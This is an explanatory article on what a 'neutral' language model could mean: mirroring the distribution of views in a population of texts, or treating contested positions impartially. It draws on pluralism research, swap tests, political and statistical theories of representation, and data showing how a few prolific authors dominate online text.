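# What a neutral language model would be: mirroring a population of texts or treating contested positions impartially

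## What are the two meanings of a neutral language model?

"Neutral" has two common meanings when applied to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can mean that a model mirrors some population, reproducing the views found there in their actual proportions. It can also mean that a model is impartial, favouring no side on a question that divides people. Both are reasonable goals, and a model can meet one without meeting the other.

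### Language models, base models and assistants

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It has no separate list of opinions, so if its answers lean towards one view, that lean is in the probabilities.

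Those probabilities come first from a corpus, the collection of texts on which developers train the model. The corpora behind leading systems contain an immense number of examples from across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers also filter out harmful material, remove duplicates and try to improve the coverage of topics and sources. A corpus is therefore a selection from what people have written. If a thousand websites carry the same petition, removing duplicates may leave a single copy.

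Likelihood training fits the model to the corpus. The model receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The goal is to give the texts in the corpus the highest possible probability, regardless of truth, fairness or the interests of a reader.

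Training on a corpus of text produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of that corpus. Given the question "Should the city expand its car-free streets?", a base model may continue with a cyclist's answer in favor, a shopkeeper's answer against, or the next item of a questionnaire. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on chosen examples and reward it for outputs that human raters prefer.

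Post-training changes how a model handles disagreement. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 short questions on controversial topics to the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. They drew five answers per question from each version and had GPT-4 sort them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat version mostly gave "both", did so more consistently across samples, and wrote about eleven times as much. Llama 2 is now old and the version they used was small, so we can infer little from the result about exactly how current systems behave. But it does show why "neutral" can mean two things. Repeated samples from a base model look something like answers from a crowd, so people can ask whether the crowd has the right mix of views, whereas a single reply from an assistant looks like one speaker's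 answer, so people ask whether it is fair.

### Mirroring

A claim that a model mirrors always needs a reference population: the people, authors, documents or words whose views the model should reproduce. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this property "distributional pluralism" and define it exactly. For a given prompt, the model must be as likely to give any particular response as the reference population is. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) writes the same norm as a formula:

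P_model(y | x) ≈ P_population(y | x)

Here x is the question and y is an answer. The left side is how often the model gives that answer, and the right side is how often the population does.

A model violates mirroring when its answers favour a position more or less often than the population does. Suppose that 70% of a population wants more car-free streets. A model that favours them in 85% of its answers is off by 15 percentage points, and so is a model that favours them in 55%. The two violate mirroring equally, although many people would call 55% more balanced.

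A good overall match can also hide errors about particular groups or views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a population of two equal groups, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that swaps these two figures still matches the overall share of 50% exactly. In another of the paper's cases, the true shares of three views are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the model produces them at 70%, 30% and 0%. Only 10% of the probability is misplaced, but the model never produces a view that one person in ten holds.

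A mirroring model draws on the same 70/30 division for a conservative user as for a progressive one. A model that echoes its user instead takes on that user's bias, a practice that Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) call "reflective neutrality" in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*.

### Impartiality

Fisher and colleagues use "neutrality" in the other sense, to mean "being impartial, that is, not favoring some political viewpoints over others". This standard applies to contested questions, those on which an impartial speaker should not take a side. People disagree about what makes a question contested, which is a large part of the difficulty, but few would dispute that abortion is contested and the shape of the Earth is not.

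A model violates impartiality most plainly when it endorses a position, for example by answering "Yes, the city should." Subtler violations are at least as common a worry. A model might make a fuller case for one position, describe it in warmer words, add caveats only to its rival, or help with one side's leaflet but refuse to write the other's. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) accordingly states that the company aims for Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis.

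Impartial treatment of a contested question does not depend directly on how many people hold each view. A 70/30 split calls for the same even treatment as a 50/50 one. But somebody has to decide which positions to include, and the number of people who hold a view can affect that decision. Sorensen and colleagues discuss a model that sets out every "reasonable" answer to a question, which they call "Overton pluralism" after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. They define an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. They also warn that a badly drawn range produces false balance, where two positions are presented as equally supported although the evidence for them is very unequal.

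Whether a text is impartial depends on what the user asked for. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes how senior experts developed editorial standards for judging model replies, treats neutrality as a property of the prompt and response together. An essay in favour of car-free streets is partisan if the user asks whether the city should expand them, but appropriate if the user asks for the best case for expanding them. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, likewise sorts prompts into kinds, including factual, loaded and open-ended, and applies separate standards to each.

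### Majority opinion and the modal answer

People who favour mirroring sometimes treat "reproduce the proportions" as if it meant "give the most common view". The second phrase can mean either the majority opinion, which is the view that more than half of a population holds, or the modal answer, which is the single answer to which a model gives the highest probability.

When there are more than two options, the most common answer can fall short of a majority. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a city where 50% of people want a broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. If a model matched those shares, broad expansion would be its most common answer but not a majority, because it would make up exactly half of the answers.

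If "answer" means an exact string of words, the most probable answer can express a minority view. Suppose that 70% of texts favour expansion and say so in seven different sentences, each equally common, while the 30% that oppose it all repeat one slogan. Each sentence in favour has a probability of 10%, and the slogan has 30%. Grouping sentences by meaning before counting them would fix this, but a language model works token by token and does no such grouping. This matters in practice because developers can lower the temperature, a setting used when a model generates text, which makes probable tokens even more probable and shifts replies towards wording that was already probable.

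### One question, four behaviours

In a simplified example, the contested question about car-free streets has only two answers. A is to expand them, and B is to keep current access. Of the relevant texts, 70% favour A and 30% favour B. Four models behave as follows.

| What the model does | Does it mirror the texts? | Is it impartial? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers A in 70% of conversations and B in 30% | Yes, across all conversations | No, each reply takes a side |
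| Always answers A | No, B disappears | No |
| Reports that 70% of the texts favour A | Yes, as a description | It endorses neither, but gives neither side's reasons |
| Sets out the cases for A and B with equal care | No, the space is equal and the shares are not | Yes |

The model that answers A in 70% of conversations satisfies the formula for mirroring. In a thousand conversations, it tells about 700 users that the city should expand its car-free streets and about 300 that it should not. Each user gets one confident opinion, with no sign that others received the opposite. A researcher who samples the model many times gets an accurate picture of the texts, but someone who asks once before a local vote gets partisan advice, with the side chosen at random by the same 70/30 odds. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that a good fit to a population does not guarantee a suitable response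 for any particular user.

A model that always answers A reproduces the texts less accurately than one that knows nothing and splits its answers evenly, even though always giving the majority view looks democratic. To match the texts, the first model would have to move 30 percentage points of probability from A to B, while the second would have to move only 20. Real surveys show the same ordering. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) measured the distance between answer distributions and those of real groups of people, with zero as a perfect match. Spreading the answers evenly scored 0.363, while always giving the group's most common answer scored 0.712.

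Reporting the shares tells every user how the texts divide, whereas sampling gives each user only one answer drawn from them. The model still mirrors the texts, but by describing them, and somebody can check the description. This is close to an ideal answer to "What do people write about this?" but a weaker one to "Should the city do it?", because it leaves out the reasons on both sides. Simply stating that most texts favour A may well nudge the user towards A. A reader can also easily mistake the shares of texts for shares of residents.

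Reporting how common each view is in a population and sampling views in those proportions are separate abilities in a language model. Meister and colleagues told models how a biased coin was weighted and asked for a flip. The probabilities the models gave to heads and tails were badly off, but the models did much better when they stated the distribution in words. The gap persisted with survey questions and with a new set of questions about which books people would read. GPT-4 scored 0.229 (lower is better) when it stated a group's distribution, 0.278 when it wrote out a sequence of thirty simulated answers, and 0.550, worse than an even split, when the researchers read the probabilities of the answer options directly. These models date from 2024, but *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural science tasks, found that most general-purpose models still describe a human distribution more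 accurately than they sample from it. The exceptions were models built specially to simulate human behaviour. Whether a model mirrors a population therefore depends on how it expresses its views.

A reply that sets out both cases with equal care is impartial, but it doesn't mirror the texts, because B gets half the space when 30% of the texts support it. A user who judged public opinion from such a reply would think the city was evenly split.

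A long reply can be neutral in both senses to a large extent, by arguing each case with equal care and then adding that 70% of the texts favour A. Sorensen and colleagues similarly suggest stating the support for each answer alongside its content, though they note that models of the time struggled to do this. Where the format allows only one word or one ticked box, the model has to answer A or B or decline, so it can't combine the two kinds of neutrality in one reply.

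### The swap test

Impartiality is harder to measure than mirroring because there is no survey figure to compare with. The usual tool is the swap test, in which the tester swaps the two sides in a prompt and checks that they also swap in the reply and nothing else changes. eWeek's *Anthropic*, an article on that company's test, gives the example of one request to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and another to argue that it weakens healthcare. A model would fail if it wrote three solid paragraphs for one request and a few bullet points for the other. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a system asked how it feels about Trump should express a similar sentiment when asked about Obama.

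Swapping the positions should not change the facts reported about each. If 70% of texts favour A, a truthful reply will attach that figure to A however the user orders the options. The model should still treat both positions the same way in length, care, tone, use of caveats and readiness to help. If the test compares only this treatment, a model must pass it to be impartial, since a model that fails has treated a position differently because of which position it is.

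A model can easily pass the test without being impartial. A model that refuses every political request passes perfectly, since its two refusals are identical. But it presents neither side's case, and Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favours whichever side is already stronger. A model that tosses a fair coin and argues for the winner also passes if the tester averages over many runs, because its chance of arguing for A under one prompt equals its chance of arguing for B under the other. Yet every reply it writes is one-sided. Fisher and colleagues refer to this possibility when they note that a model may be neutral in expectation and biased in specific instances. The coin has to be fair. A model that answers A in 70% of conversations fails the test, because swapping the sides in the prompt does not turn its 70% for A into 70% for B.

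Testers therefore add other checks. Anthropic's evaluation also looks at how well a chatbot engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Testers can detect a model that passes by refusing to answer from its high refusal rate, and one that picks sides at random by checking whether each reply engages with opposing perspectives.

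### Two meanings in the research

Researchers use the words "neutrality" and "bias" for both ideas, often without saying which they mean. Fisher and colleagues define neutrality as impartiality, and *NewsBench* tests whether a response favours a partisan position. Many other studies compare models with surveys. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their central question as whether a model's answers to a subjective question have the same distribution as those of a human reference population.

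Whether a model's answers match a population's is a legitimate finding, but calling a mismatch "political bias" causes problems. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) had an early version of GPT-4 answer a Pew Research Center political quiz 200 times in the role of an average American, then compared its average answers with those of real respondents. Across 19 questions, the answers of real average Americans already followed those of left-wing Americans more closely than those of right-wing Americans, with a regression slope of 0.447 on the left-wing answers. GPT-4's slope was 0.752. Motoki and colleagues treat 0.447 as the baseline and the excess as bias. That is the right comparison for a model told to impersonate an average American, because the request is for a description of a population. It would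 be a strange standard for a model asked its view of a policy, because a model that leaned exactly as far as the public does would count as unbiased. For images, Motoki and colleagues apply the other standard, impartial treatment, and object that ChatGPT refused some images from a right-wing perspective and none from a left-wing one. That is a failed swap test, which can be established without a survey.

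Studies in this line check whether a model scores at the zero point of a political test or matches some distribution of human answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), who propose a definition based on approval from opposing groups, observe that nobody has argued that either result is "neutral". A survey distribution can serve as a target for mirroring once someone has given a reason to mirror that population, but its accuracy does not make it impartial.

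Some definitions of neutrality combine both meanings. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit in which language models rated the political neutrality of encyclopedia articles, adapted its criteria from Wikipedia's policy on neutral point of view. It defines a neutral article as one that presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" and avoids taking sides. An article on car-free streets that gave 70% of its length to the case for A could arguably meet the first requirement, while a reader who favours B could reasonably say that it broke the second. To check whether their wording mattered, the auditors removed the definition from the prompt and had 100 pairs of articles rated again, and the verdicts hardly changed. This supports the comparison between the two encyclopedias, but it also means that the models already had some notion of neutrality without being given a definition,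 and the check doesn't show which of the two meanings it was.

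## Where do the two meanings come from?

The idea of neutrality as mirroring comes from arguments about representation in politics and statistics, while the idea of neutrality as impartiality comes from moral philosophy and the liberal view that a state should not take sides between its citizens' ways of life. Both ideas had unsolved problems long before anyone applied them to language models, and most of those problems apply there too.

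### Resembling people and acting for them

Political theorists usually start with Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which examines how people use the word "representation" and distinguishes four views of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes these views and the test each implies. The formalistic view covers only how representatives get their position and whether constituents can remove them, so it contains no standard of good conduct. On the symbolic view, representatives are good if the people they represent accept them. On the descriptive view, what matters is how accurately they resemble those people, and on the substantive view, whether their actions serve those people's interests.

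Mirroring is descriptive representation applied to a model, and it requires only an accurate resemblance. A parliament with the same share of tenants as the population might still pass a housing law that harms tenants. Similarly, reproducing tenants' opinions about that law in the right proportions does not establish whether the law would help them.

Resembling a group doesn't confer authority to speak for it either. Voters choose their representatives and can vote them out, but the people whose posts are in a corpus never chose the model. Pitkin saw a tension between descriptive representation and accountability, because representatives can answer for their actions but hardly for whom they resemble.

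The two ideas are easy to confuse in English because "represent" covers both. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* notes that German has separate verbs, *vertreten* for acting on someone's behalf and *darstellen* for portraying something. "This model represents the public" could mean either. The paper also criticises Pitkin's phrase "standing for" because it hides that a portrayal always shows its subject *as* something. For example, a survey that reports a 70/30 split on car-free streets portrays a city as divided into two camps, but the same residents would look different if the questionnaire had included a third option.

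None of this leads to impartiality. Someone who acts for dairy farmers ought to take the side of dairy farmers.

### The representative sample

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) recounts similar trouble that statisticians have had with the word "representative". In 1895 Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that statisticians could study part of a population instead of counting all of it. Some members thought the idea dangerous. Kiaer promised that the sample would be an "approximate miniature" of the population, and compared the two to a small barrel and a large one. If repeated draws from both barrels show the same mixture, a statistician can learn about the large one by examining the small one.

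Chasalow and Levy call the goal behind this image "universal representativeness", meaning a proportionate match on every variable at once. This is impossible because nobody can check every variable, and the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables.

Statisticians then disagreed about how to get even a limited match. Random selection removes the selector's discretion and is accurate on average, but any one sample can be badly off. Purposive selection matches the sample to the population on a known characteristic, in the hope that it will then match on others. For example, to estimate the average length of people's right arms, one could pick people whose left arms are of average length. This works because the two lengths are closely correlated, but few things that interest a pollster are. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead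 of the sample. A sample drawn by a representative method can be out of proportion to the population, as long as the statistician knows each person's chance of selection and can weight the results accordingly. Nobody knows those chances for a corpus scraped from the web, so it can't be weighted this way.

William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed the uses of "representative sample" in a series of papers beginning in 1979. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) lists six uses from the first surveys. The table applies each use to a collection of texts about car-free streets.

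| What "representative" means | What it would mean for the collection |
|---|---|
| General acclaim | The collector calls the texts representative and offers no evidence |
| Absence of selective forces | Nobody chose texts for the views in them |
| Miniature of the population | 70% of the texts favour expansion because 70% of residents do |
| Typical or ideal case | The collection is one article that an average resident might have written |
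| Coverage | Every view appears at least once |
| A method specified later | The collector uses the word as a label for a sampling procedure and then describes it |

These uses conflict. A collection with one text for each view covers every view but in the wrong proportions. Ten texts drawn at random involve no selective force, but about 60% of the time they will miss a view found in one text in twenty. *Statistics and language* counts nine definitions across Kruskal and Mosteller's four papers. Even within one definition, a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another, as *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) points out. A corpus might match a country's mix of ages but not its mix of political views.

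When neutrality means mirroring, "representative" describes a miniature of the population of texts, with each kind of text in the same proportion. A developer who calls a corpus "representative" may mean only that it covers many kinds of text.

### How both ideas reached machine learning

According to Chasalow and Levy, the statistical idea of representativeness came into machine learning through data, and the political idea through participation. A standard assumption in machine learning is that training examples follow the same distribution as the cases the system will handle in use, and people call data that satisfy it representative. People who want affected communities to have a say in a system's design call for representative participation, in which the participants' resemblance to the community is meant to give the result some legitimacy.

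The two can differ, as an older case in Chasalow and Levy's history shows. In 1862 the *American Agriculturist* asked its readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to estimate the local crops, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were useful because they were unlike other farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, farmers began to report only on their own farms, so it became important whether those farms resembled the rest. Probability sampling eventually solved this problem, and it ended the department's long relationships with its volunteers. The people whose writing makes up a web corpus were neither chosen for their judgement nor sampled by a known method.

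Machine learning researchers also use "representation bias" both for a dataset that is out of proportion to the population and for one that is in proportion but has too few examples from small groups for the system to work well for them. Some researchers therefore call a dataset representative when every group has an equal share. Suppose 90% of a city's residents live outside the centre, and 75% of them favour car-free streets, compared with 25% of those who live in the centre. Support would be 70% in a dataset proportional to the population and 50% in one that gives the two groups equal weight, and either dataset could be called representative.

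Deciding who belongs in the population sometimes means judging who ought to count. Chasalow and Levy cite the historian Sarah Igo's suggestion that early Gallup polls included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes, partly because these groups did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter. Gallup still advertised the polls as a way to restore the voice of the common man.

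### Impartial between whom, and in what respect?

Philosophers treat impartiality, in its broadest sense, as a formal notion with no moral content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts Bernard Gert's analysis, on which a person is impartial towards a group in a certain respect if what they do in that respect does not depend on which members of the group gain or lose. A professor on a hiring committee can be impartial between the candidates. She can also be impartial between her own children in the care she gives them, while preferring them to everyone else's children.

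A claim that a model is impartial should say between whom and in what respect, just as a claim that a model mirrors should say what it mirrors. A model might treat the two largest parties impartially but neglect a third. It could also be impartial in the length of its replies but not in their tone.

Formal impartiality can also be wrong. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a father tosses a coin to decide which of his two sons will get a family heirloom, although he has already promised it to one of them. The toss is impartial but ignores the promise. Similarly, a model would be impartial but unhelpful if it treated two rival factual claims alike when strong evidence supports only one of them.

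A professor who is impartial between job candidates chooses one on merit, but being impartial between their children means caring for them equally, whatever their merits. Rival answers to a factual question are more like the candidates, and rival positions on a contested question are more like the children. This suggests that false balance comes from treating rival factual answers equally, whatever their merits. The analogy doesn't settle which questions are factual and which are contested, and some definitions of impartiality only appear to settle it. John Stuart Mill, for example, described impartiality as being influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case, which the encyclopedia calls circular. A developer who adopted his definition would still need to know what those considerations were.

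Brad Hooker gives a more practical account of applying rules impartially. On his view, a rule may itself draw distinctions, and someone is partial in applying it when favouritism leads them away from those distinctions. The rule "Present well-established findings as established" treats positions differently, but a model would follow it impartially if it applied it regardless of which political side a finding embarrassed.

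### Neutrality of intention, justification and effect

Political philosophers usually apply the demand for impartiality to the state. Alan Montefiore, who edited *Neutrality and Impartiality* (1975), a book about universities and political commitment, held that to be neutral in a conflict is to do one's best to help or hinder the parties equally. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz distinguished comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything that affects the conflict, from narrow neutrality, which covers only the help that the parties want because of the conflict. A model that writes equally good leaflets for the cyclists' and shopkeepers' campaigns is neutral in the narrow sense. If it also does the shopkeepers' bookkeeping, which leaves them more time to campaign, it may no longer be neutral in the comprehensive sense. Only narrow neutrality is workable for an assistant with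 millions of users, because it could hardly keep track of these indirect effects.

Raz rejected the neutral state and thought that governments may promote valuable ways of life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls defended one form of neutrality, in which the state should not aim to favour any comprehensive doctrine, a religious or moral view of how to live one's life as a whole. But he abandoned the idea that the state's institutions could affect all such doctrines equally.

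Philosophers distinguish neutrality of intention, of justification and of effect. A law that closes shops on Sundays is neutral in intention if the legislators did not mean to favour Christians. It is neutral in justification if the case for it, such as a shared day of rest, doesn't depend on Christianity being true. It is not neutral in effect, because a Jewish shopkeeper who also closes on Saturday loses a second day of trade. Garimella (1995), in *Impartiality and neutrality*, observes that a policy with a neutral justification may still leave some ways of life better off than others. Waldron (1998), in *Neutrality, Political*, groups neutral intentions with neutral reasons and describes equal impact as the stricter requirement.

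Neutrality of intention is easier to apply to developers than to replies. A company may sincerely want a model without a slant but release one that produces better arguments for one side. The company's intention matters when people assign blame, but it is poor evidence of whether the model's replies are neutral.

Neutrality of justification applies to the rules behind the replies. A developer can defend the rule "argue each case with equal care" to both a cyclist and a shopkeeper without assuming that either is right. The rule "leave out the shopkeepers' case because it is selfish" is not neutral in this sense, because its justification depends on a judgment against the shopkeepers. Outsiders can check for this kind of neutrality only if they can see the rules. A model can also follow a neutral rule badly, so somebody still has to examine how the replies treat each side, as the swap test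 does.

Researchers could test neutrality of effect by asking readers for their views before and after a reply. But equal effect is the wrong target. Readers who have heard only one side may move towards the other when they see its best arguments, and a model could prevent this only by making those arguments worse. An unequal effect is a reason to recheck the reply, but it doesn't by itself show that the reply was partial.

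A model can stay impartial on many questions that a government has to decide, because it can set out both cases without choosing between them. The city, by contrast, must either close the street to cars or leave it open, and Garimella concludes that even a neutral resolution leaves the parties with a partly unwelcome outcome. But a model can't be neutral about everything. Waldron argues that anyone who bases neutrality on a value such as equality or individual autonomy cannot also be neutral about that value. For example, a developer who wants users to make up their own minds disagrees with people who think that a trustworthy authority should tell them how to live.

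### Wikipedia and British broadcasting

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, the source of the encyclopedia audit's criteria, combines the two meanings. Editors must describe disputes without joining them and must not state contested opinions as facts, which is impartiality. They must also give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, which is a form of mirroring.

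Wikipedia's neutrality policy weighs views by how common they are in reliable sources, and expressly excludes their popularity among the public or Wikipedia's editors. The main article on the Earth therefore gives no space to belief in a flat Earth, however many people hold it. If 70% of social media posts favoured car-free streets while newspapers and transport research were evenly divided, an article would give both sides equal space.

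The policy can combine both ideas because impartiality governs the article's tone and mirroring governs how much space each view gets. It also offers some protection against false balance, since views that don't hold up against the evidence tend to become rare in careful publications. All of this depends on which sources are chosen as reliable. If they lean one way, the article will lean the same way, even if its tone is impartial.

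British broadcasting rules start from impartiality and adjust it. Ofcom, the regulator, requires broadcasters to present news with "due impartiality". Its code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters need not give every view equal time, but on major political controversies they must include a suitably wide range of significant views and give them due weight. The code leaves that weight to editorial judgement and doesn't base it on a count, whereas Wikipedia's editors can at least argue about how many sources take each view.

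The code also lets broadcasters achieve balance across clearly linked programmes, which the same viewer can watch. That rule doesn't justify a model taking opposite sides in different users' conversations, because each user sees only their own.

### GPT-2 and the labour market

The choice between mirroring and equal treatment also arises outside political disputes. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) studied the smallest version of GPT-2, a now-obsolete OpenAI model that was then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They had it complete 396,000 sentences such as "The woman works as a ..." and compared the jobs it produced with US labour statistics for 2019. The comparison raised the question, still open, of whether a model should mirror the actual distribution of jobs or treat groups equally.

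After the researchers adjusted for the actual make-up of the workforce, GPT-2's split between women and men in a given job was fairly close to the real one. Where it differed, it was usually closer to an even split. On average, it overestimated women's share by 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they held less than a quarter of posts, and underestimated it by 6.5 points in jobs where they held more than three quarters.

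GPT-2 matched the real workforce less closely on which jobs women do. The five most common jobs accounted for 41% of its answers for women, against 17% in the real workforce. It gave nursing as the job for 11% of women, when the true figure was about 4%. If a model triples the number of nurses among both women and men, the share of nurses who are women stays the same. A model can therefore match a population on the share of women in each job and still be far off on the share of women who do each job.

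Kirk and colleagues were sure that a model should not exaggerate existing inequalities, but less sure whether it should reflect or correct them. A fully corrected model would give women and men the same jobs. In Gert's terms, it would be impartial between them with respect to occupation, and it would pass a swap test, but it would be wrong about who does which jobs in the United States. Matching labour statistics is also different from matching what people write. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the lean towards parity may come from texts that focus on exceptions, such as men who work as nurses. If so, mirroring its texts more closely would make a model less accurate about the workforce.

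Chasalow and Levy describe a much older dispute of the same kind. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged African Americans the standard price for policies that paid two thirds of the standard benefit, citing mortality figures from the 1870 census and other data. Opponents replied that figures from so soon after slavery did not determine the future, and that African Americans had a right to equal treatment even if the figures were accurate.

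### Three kinds of pluralism

The current technical vocabulary comes from Sorensen and colleagues, who separate distributional, Overton and steerable pluralism. Distributional pluralism is mirroring, and Wu and Bodhwani add a term for the reference population to its formula:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here M is the model, H the humans and g the declared reference group, such as the residents of one country. Leaving g out hides the choice of group, which matters because the same answers can match one group and misrepresent another. The human answers are estimated from a limited number of people, so the target is also uncertain.

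Overton pluralism asks a model to give every reasonable answer, regardless of how common each one is. This is Kruskal and Mosteller's "coverage", restricted to reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that researchers could survey people, group similar answers and keep those above some minimum level of support. Covering all the answers is most of what impartiality requires on a contested question, but a model could list every position and still describe one with contempt.

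A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective on request. If asked to reply as a shopkeeper who opposes car-free streets, it should give an answer that follows from that outlook. The closest earlier idea is Pitkin's account of acting for someone, although the model serves a stated perspective and may have no information about the person's interests. Each reply takes a side, so any impartiality depends on whether the model serves the different sides equally well. A label like "shopkeeper" covers people who disagree with each other about cars, and Sorensen and colleagues note that such broad labels invite stereotypes. They also note that somebody must decide which perspectives to allow.

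Researchers have given the three kinds of pluralism unequal attention. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 works by the kind of pluralism and the human group each addressed, counting some works more than once. Of the 38 entries, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton. One likely reason is that surveys already report the share of people who give each answer, which researchers can use to test distributional pluralism, but there is no official list of reasonable answers for testing Overton pluralism.

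Distributional pluralism often lacks a target distribution. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whose distribution a general system like ChatGPT should match. They add that for many open-ended requests, it is unclear whether data exist on how often people would give each response.

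## Whose views does a body of online text record?

A mirroring model needs a target distribution of views, and the distribution in a corpus depends on whether the reference population is people, authors, documents or tokens. For example, a view held by a minority of people can dominate the documents.

A count of people covers everyone in a stated group, including those who have never written anything online. A count of authors covers only those who wrote something in the corpus, each counted once. Counting documents gives an author of fifty posts fifty times the weight of an author of one, and counting tokens also gives longer posts more weight. People who want a model to mirror "what the public thinks" have a count of people in mind, but likelihood training is closest to a count of tokens, because the model learns from each token.

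### From 1,000 residents to a corpus

Suppose a city has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 want more car-free streets (view A) and 400 want to keep current access (view B). Almost none of them write about it. Twelve supporters of A write 10 posts each, and 20 supporters of B write 50 posts each. A developer collects every post and applies a filter that keeps half of A's posts and a quarter of B's, perhaps because B's posts are shorter and more careless. The remaining posts average 300 tokens for A and 100 for B.

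| What is counted | A | B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Authors | 12 | 20 | 62.5% |
| Posts written | 120 | 1,000 | 89% |
| Posts after the filter | 60 | 250 | 81% |
| Tokens after the filter | 18,000 | 25,000 | 58% |

The filter is twice as strict with B's posts, but B's share of the posts is still about twice its share of the residents. The filter would have to keep A's posts 12.5 times as often as B's to bring B back to 40% of the posts. Shares measured in tokens are closer to the residents' actual views, but only because A's posts happen to be longer. A corpus can approach the public's proportions because its errors cancel out, and nobody could tell this from the corpus alone.

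A person's weight in a corpus is the product of what happens at each step:

weight = pieces written × copies of each × share of copies collected × share of those kept × tokens per piece × times repeated in training

The formula is exact if each factor describes only what remained after the previous step. This matters because the steps affect each other. For example, a crawler (a program that collects web pages) is more likely to find a post that appears on many sites. The weight is zero if any factor is zero, as is the case for 968 of the 1,000 residents.

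The same multiplication works for groups. There are 0.67 B-holders for every A-holder. B-holders are 2.5 times as likely to write (5% against 2%), those who write produce 5 times as many posts each, and the filter keeps their posts half as often. Multiplying these ratios gives about 4.2 B posts for every A post, so B posts make up about 81% of those that remain after filtering.

A factor changes the expected shares only if it differs between the groups. If A-holders and B-holders had the same mix of silent, occasional and obsessive writers, B would have 40% of the posts on average, however unequal that mix was.

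Unequal volume still makes a corpus less reliable, because a few people's views count for so much. Pew Research Center's *Contending with the 80/20 rule when studying online behavior* describes a fictional set of 1,000 Twitter accounts. Of these, 999 tweet once, and one tweets 1,000 times about the Philadelphia Eagles football team, so half of the tweets are about a team that 0.1% of the accounts mention. Suppose instead that all the tweets were about car-free streets, which 40% of the account holders opposed. About 70% of the tweets would express opposition if the most active account's holder was opposed, and about 20% if not. Statisticians would say that these 1,999 tweets have an effective sample size of about four, meaning that they estimate the account holders' views about as precisely as four people drawn at random.

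### How few people write most of the posts

The best measurements come from social media, where researchers can link posts to accounts. Wojcik and Hughes (2019), in *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,791 American adults who used Twitter (now X) and were willing to share their account names. They estimated that the most active 10% of users wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. The median user in that group tweeted 138 times a month, compared with twice a month for the median user in the other 90%.

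Political writing is even more concentrated. Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* examined 1.1 million tweets that 2,427 survey respondents posted between June 2018 and June 2019, and used a machine learning model to find those that mentioned national politics. The study found that 10% of users wrote 97% of the political tweets, and that a group of heavy political tweeters, 6% of users, wrote 73%.

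In *A lurking bias*, Vuorio and Horne (2023) tested the "1% rule" that 1% of an online community's members create most of its content, 9% contribute a little and 90% mostly read. Among the 2.5 million accounts that commented on Reddit in January 2015, the most active 1% wrote 25% of the comments and the most active 10% wrote 68%. In a smaller set of tweets with two hashtags from Gamergate, a 2014 dispute about video games and feminism, the most active 1% wrote 37% and the most active 10% wrote 79%.

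Vuorio and Horne consider the rule a good generalisation, though not a precise fit. Their Reddit figures support a weaker claim, since the top 1% of accounts wrote a quarter of the comments rather than most of them. They also report that activity follows Zipf's law, under which an account's number of comments is inversely proportional to its rank. Taken literally, that would give the top 1% about 70% of the comments, so the real distribution was much less steep. But their data leave out everyone who read Reddit without commenting, so the people who wrote most of the comments were a smaller share of all readers than these percentages suggest.

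Percentages like these depend on the platform, the topic and whether the researchers count silent users, so no single figure describes "the internet". But the general pattern is well established. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Oswald, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) calls it the production–consumption gap and describes it as a consistent finding across time, platforms and cultural contexts.

### Do active writers hold different views?

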